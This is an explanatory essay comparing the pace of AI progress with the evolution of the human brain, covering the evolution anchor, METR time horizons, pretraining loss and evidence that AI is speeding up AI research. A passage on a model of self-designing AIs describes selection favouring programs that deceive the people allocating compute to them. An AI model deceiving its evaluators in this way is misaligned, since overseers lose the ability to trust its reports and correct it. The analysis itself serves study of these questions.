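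But designers can skip much of that search. If each useful mutation had a 1% advantage, chance eliminated 98% of them, so about 80,000 must have appeared to produce the 1,600 that succeeded. A designer who recognised every useful mutation would need only a fiftieth as many attempts. The same mutations also arose repeatedly. The genome allows only about 9 billion single-base changes, so 140 billion mutations would produce each one about 16 times. The repeats gave useful mutations another chance after an unlucky start, and a designer who never lost a good idea wouldn't need them.

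Most mutations also fall in DNA that does little or nothing. If about 10% of the genome matters, a designer who edited only that part would need a tenth as many attempts. Together, these two reductions lower the number of attempts per success from 90 million to about 180,000, or from 900 million to 1.8 million. The designer would need a perfect test of whether a change helps, but wouldn't need to understand how a brain works.

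The rest has to come from understanding. The figure of 180,000 tries per success is for random edits. Engineers don't edit at random, so their ideas should work far more often. How much more often depends on the problem. When partial solutions don't help, engineers have to guess too, and no one can make 10¹⁰⁰ guesses. So Yudkowsky goes too far when he argues that selection is such a poor designer that even a problem it needed 10¹⁰⁰ tries to solve can't be very hard in absolute terms.

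### What a trial costs

A population needs few extra resources to test a mutation, because the animal that carries it would probably have been born anyway. Testing an idea in AI can require training a new model, and nobody can afford 180,000 of the most expensive training runs. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, these cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

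The number of smaller training runs a data centre can complete is growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs each month. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Even at 225 a month, 180,000 trials would take 67 years.

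Most ideas don't need a test that large. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. If a thousandth of GPT-4's computing is enough for a trial, the Wisconsin site could run 225,000 trials a month and finish all 180,000 in less than four weeks. Natural selection has no equivalent of a small-scale test, since every mutation is tested in a whole animal over its lifetime.

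The cost of searching for improvements depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. An improvement that helps only at full scale has to be tested at full scale, and even the richest developers can run few such tests. An idea that works in a small model may also fail in a large one.

### A billion updates against one round of selection

Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, where an update is a small change in response to experience. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches later generations, about 120,000 updates' worth survives.

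The calculation treats one round of selection as equal to one update in one brain, even though a round of selection combines the results of thousands of lives. Hledík and colleagues gave 600 bits per generation as the theoretical limit for a population of 10,000 with modest differences in fitness. If selection reached that limit and each brain update were worth one bit, culture would be only 200 times as fast as selection. But Pope counts the updates in a single brain, and a population whose members learned different things would accumulate knowledge faster. Nobody has measured how much learning survives or how much of it repeats what earlier generations knew.

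More importantly, the updates change what a brain knows, while genes still specify how it grows and learns. A billion updates might teach someone to make a spear, but they wouldn't give that person's children a larger cortex. Pope's comparison is therefore little evidence about how fast anyone can design a better brain.

### How much computing did evolution do?

Cotra tried to estimate how much computing would be enough to train transformative AI. One of the estimates, the evolution anchor, assumes that developers would need as much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons. Cotra multiplies three rough figures:

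10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand connections between its neurons. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10% in the forecast and used it mainly as a high-end figure. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computing or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

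The human line accounts for less than a millionth of the evolution anchor. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. Multiplying this by the 2.4 to 24 billion births since the split from chimpanzees gives at most about 10³⁴ operations. This is an overestimate, because many people died young and early members of the line had smaller brains.

The highest estimate Our World in Data reports for any AI model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, so another model may have used more.

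| What the computing covers | Operations | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ | 1/9,400 |
| One human brain to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 1/940 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| All brains on the human line since the split | 2.4 × 10³³ to 2.4 × 10³⁴ | 2.6 to 26 million times |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times |

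At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations per second, the world's animals took about a minute and a half to do as much computing as GPT-6 Astra's training used. Cotra pointed out that if engineers were no more efficient than selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra should not be much more capable. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

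This is strong evidence that developers don't have to repeat evolution's search, but it doesn't show that their search is 100 trillion times as efficient. GPT-6 Astra learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and who had inherited most of the answers from their cultures. Natural selection worked without such examples. The training figure also leaves out much of the developers' own search, including experiments on ideas they abandoned, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines it as the computing used for a model's initial training and later fine-tuning.

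Critics have also argued that 10⁴¹ is too low, because it covers animals' brains but not the world they lived in. A brain can't evolve without things to see, eat and avoid, so repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating an environment too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several estimates of how much computation this would add. Nuño Sempere's estimate adds from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, too little to affect the total. Simulating the whole Earth would take 10⁴⁵ operations by one method, and 10⁶⁰ if the simulation had to include every molecule.

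The right figure depends on how detailed the environment must be, which nobody knows. Doubling Cotra's total would provide 20 billion operations per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That should be enough for fairly detailed physics, but not for chemistry. Ahuja and Schmidt could not improve on the existing estimates, so they started instead from all the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun, and assumed that nature turns energy into computing no more efficiently than a human body does. This gave an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰, a fifth of Cotra's figure. But the limit applies only to the computing that took place in nature, and simulating nature on a computer might take far more.

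The objection matters most to someone who plans to repeat evolution. A model trained on text needs no simulated world, and results so far suggest it can learn a lot from text. If developers do need a huge search, they may be able to run a larger one than today's figures suggest. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, one training run would match the computing done by all the brains on the human line in 10 to 12 years, and by evolution as a whole in about 22. But growth may slow before then. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the data, attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

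### One improving mind, or many separate innovations?

Engineers could improve minds much faster than selection did without any single AI getting far ahead of the others. Robin Hanson, the economist who analysed hard steps in evolution, expects progress to remain spread out. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, which Hanson has not confirmed, economic growth comes from many people and firms who each make small discoveries and build on one another's. On this view, none of them contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and this won't change when some of the researchers are machines. AI would then advance mainly through the combined work of the world economy. That could still be very fast by historical standards, since Hanson has predicted that the economy will double at intervals of between a month and a year.

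The genetic evidence partly fits this account. The 1,600 brain changes arose in many different people, and recombination brought them together over thousands of generations. The human line as a whole still became far more capable than chimpanzees, because none of its improvements could spread to them.

Yudkowsky uses the same contrast to explain why the most advanced national economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead, since discoveries spread between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Whether one AI could pull far ahead depends on whether its improvements spread in this way. If developers keep their methods secret, or their systems are too different to share parts, one project could leave the others behind as humans left chimpanzees behind. If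 methods leak, or rivals soon rediscover them, Hanson is more likely to be right.

The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, much economic growth is slow because it takes time to build the factories and train the workers needed to use new ideas. AI systems that improve their own software could skip some of these delays. Progress might then speed up a great deal, whether in one project or across thousands, even if each improvement led to only as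 many further improvements as before.

### When AI systems design their descendants

If AI systems design their own successors, and people choose which ones to run, the result is partly engineering and partly selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. In this model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing that people allocate to its descendants.

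Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a program may design a successor that has little in common with it. In Harris's model, no line of descent returns to an earlier program, so the possible designs form a tree that branches forever.

In biology, a theorem by Ronald Fisher implies that average fitness never falls when there is no mutation. It rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 2, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.67. Harris shows that self-designing programs have no such guarantee. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse than its parent, people have no better alternative to choose and fitness can fall to zero.

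A program's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at designing successful descendants of their own. Suppose programs A and B start with equal shares of computing. A's share doubles in the first generation and then stays the same, while B's stays the same in the first generation and then grows by half in each later one. After three generations, B's line has 2.25 times its original share and A's has twice its original share. It can therefore be worth accepting a temporary fall in fitness, as an engineer may accept a prototype that works worse than the old model.

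Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants remain just like it. Locking keeps a good design available while selection increases its share. This should be easier to arrange in AI development than in nature, because a stored program doesn't mutate. But the highest reachable level may be well below the best possible, since some designs may never appear among the first program's descendants. The proof also doesn't show how long the process takes, so it isn't evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff.

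The model leaves out communication between AI systems and their ability to learn from one another's designs. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about how far improvements spread, so the model can't settle their disagreement.

Fitness in the model also need not mean intelligence. If people allocate computing power based on their impressions of programs, a program can gain by misleading them. Harris finds that when both real ability and deception add to fitness, selection favours both. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks. Otherwise, each generation of AI might look better to its evaluators partly because it had become better at deceiving them.

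## Does the measured progress of AI fit the argument?

Measurements of AI can test three predictions that follow from the argument about evolution. AI should improve much faster than brains evolved, because designers have advantages that natural selection lacks. Its progress should not slow sharply as it approaches human ability. And progress should speed up further once AI systems do much of the research on AI.

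The prediction about pace is very easy to meet, because human brains took hundreds of thousands of years to change much, and AI would have to make no progress for millennia to be as slow. The prediction about human ability is easier to test. If AI quickly reached the level of skilled people and then stopped improving, on tasks where it is possible to do better than people, that would count against it. The prediction about AI research would be in doubt if AI took over most of the work and progress went no faster than before.

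### How long a task can AI complete?

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same set. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

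In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. METR first reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold a year.

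The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR revised its tasks and testing software. Of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

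In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people matter. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones.

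Forecasters have struggled to judge the trend even a few months ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to Cotra's January forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

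A model with a long horizon on METR's tasks may not be able to work alone for a day in an office. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the projection for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and much real work has neither. Naam also considers the objection that some of the staff's requests may have been impossible, which would make the true gap smaller, though only a very large correction would close it.

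### What pretraining loss adds

Another measure, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), doesn't depend on timing people. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and better predictions lower the loss.

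*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later stages mainly harness it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code that they had not seen in training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterward.

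The break fits the idea that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the sudden fall came from accumulated research being released together, the average over the whole period is a better measure of the rate. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, still about twice the earlier rate. A few more models should show whether the fast fall continues.

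The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the scores may not account for this change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small.

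Loss also leaves out a great deal of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and stressed that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. So roughly half of the improvement in these models came from something other than better prediction.

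### Comparing AI with brain growth

How much faster AI is improving than the human brain evolved depends almost entirely on the choice of measure. In Gingerich's fossils, brain volume grew by 52% per million years, doubling about every 1.7 million years. AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, about 5.5 million times as fast. The probability of the correct token has lately risen by 17% a year, about 370,000 times as fast as brain volume grew. At the slower rate from before 2026, the ratio is about 50,000.

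None of these ratios compares abilities. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have no scale for AI on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but Lewis points out that a small increase in score could mean a large one in ability, or the reverse.

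Time horizons illustrate the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

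Brain volume has the same problem, since nobody knows how much ability a doubling adds. The ratios are so large that AI passes the test of pace on any of them. But we can't tell from them whether AI gains as much ability in a year as the human line gained in fifty thousand years or in five million.

### Does progress slow near human ability?

Progress on tasks with checkable answers shows no sign of a plateau at human level. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, and horizons kept doubling. Fithian found that, up to about 30 minutes, horizons could grow without models becoming much more capable. The best models passed that point before March 2025, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

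Some observers expected progress to have slowed by now. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing. Developers can raise spending on a stage of training very quickly only while it is a small part of their budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that the acceleration could be a one-time effect, which would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. METR's November doubling time still equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, though the forecast covers another year.

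Models have done poorly on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. It warns that progress on other abilities may not have sped up.

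AI is therefore well past skilled people in some kinds of work and behind them in others, so there is no single moment of "near human ability" at which a slowdown should appear. The difference seems to depend more on how easily developers can score the work than on how well people do it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that nothing special happens at the human level. But choosing a research direction is hard to score, and AI would need to do it well to run AI research without people. Yudkowsky doesn't address this difficulty in his argument about evolution.

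### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, which let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

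Outsiders can check very little of this. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The main public evidence is a chart of scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump could come from a larger model, in which case the continuing acceleration is real but smaller than twofold.

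Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its recent progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI systems help DeepMind's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster pace than before.

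But "a major factor" is not a measurement, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. Frequent releases don't show that each model improved on the last by as much as earlier models did. Google's internal data also look less dramatic, since Naam's comparison implies that AI has a horizon of only about nine minutes on the staff's own work. AI could still contribute a lot by doing many short tasks, but people would have to choose the tasks and combine the results.

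People also still seem to be needed for the parts of research that are hard to score, such as designing evaluations, where the models produced nothing that METR's staff could use. AI could therefore write most of a laboratory's code while the pace of discovery still depended largely on its researchers.

### Computing, money and staff

The evolutionary argument also leaves out how much more developers have been spending each year. Natural selection improved brains in a population whose size changed little compared with AI budgets. In a year when time horizons grow tenfold, the computing used to train notable models grows about 4.3-fold if it follows the trend since 2010. Nobody knows how fast horizons would grow if spending stayed the same.

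In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) separates the inputs with a model in which a system's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. AI researchers can improve the methods but can't produce more computing. If the overall pace doubled while training computing grew no faster, the methods must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Those figures imply that growth in training computing supplied between a third and a half of Anthropic's progress before the speed-up, and that its share would now be between a sixth and a quarter.

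Finding better methods also takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it nine times as much. Researchers have also used up some of the easy ideas since the speed-up began, which raises the present requirement to perhaps ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

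Based on the same model, Cotra suggests that before AI helped much, each improvement in methods took more work than the one before, and progress stayed steady because companies kept hiring people and buying chips. A steady trend in AI therefore doesn't show that improvements stayed equally easy to find. Similarly, stronger selection could have hidden falling returns in the evolution of the human brain.

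### Yudkowsky's forecast of a stall or a breakthrough

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky sorted the possible futures of self-improving AI by *k*, how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The term comes from nuclear reactors, where *k* is the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He called the outcome an intelligence fizzle if *k* is below 1, an intelligence combustion if it is slightly above 1, and an intelligence explosion if it is far above 1 and each round of improvement is short.

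In a fizzle, returns might grow only with the logarithm of effort. A thousand units of work would then bring a gain of about 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and reinvesting that gain would raise it only to 6.915. A combustion looks like ordinary economic growth spread across many firms, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expected self-improving AI to hit a bottleneck or break through it, rather than advance steadily. Growth is steady without outside help only if *k*, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, stays in a narrow range. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to nine more in total before the process dies out. If *k* is 2, seven rounds of improvement multiply the effect 128 times.

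AI then progressed quickly and fairly steadily for more than a decade, with no lasting stall and no explosion. The forecast of either a stall or a breakthrough was wrong if it was about AI in general. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that people did nearly all of the research in those years, so the forecast did not apply until AI began to contribute.

Fermi's reactor also shows why human help can make progress look steady. When his team drew out the control rod in stages, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time as long as *k* was below 1. In the simplest model, the level reached is a constant outside supply multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). If researchers are the outside supply, AI that doubles their progress corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a *k* between 0.23 and 0.67. By this calculation, even Anthropic is well short of an explosion. But the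 calculation includes the help from each improvement only once, whereas a better model keeps speeding up research until another replaces it, so the true *k* could be closer to 1.

Still, the forecast left too little room for a long period in which AI helps with research, at first slightly and then a great deal, while people remain essential. The labs now seem to be in such a period, and it looks more like Hanson's combustion than like either outcome Yudkowsky expected.

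In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's loss data in November 2026 by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is consistent with his remark in 2013 that no one understood minds well enough to do for AI what Fermi had done for uranium. His response is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a smooth curve to predict what the next model will do, but it does not make a forecast that the curve would not be smooth any more accurate.

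Several people who expected slower progress have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra now argues that if the acceleration continued, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Naam, however, has become more sceptical of such projections. He says the internal data from OpenAI and Google should make others more sceptical too, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

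Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing. Continued acceleration depends on a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI.

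Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the link from capability to labour. They are weaker evidence about the link from labour to research effort. The pace doubled without faster growth in computing, which rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not find them without larger training runs. Davidson thinks the case for the link from research effort back to capability is only a little stronger than before. He is still uncertain whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but he thinks full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without one.
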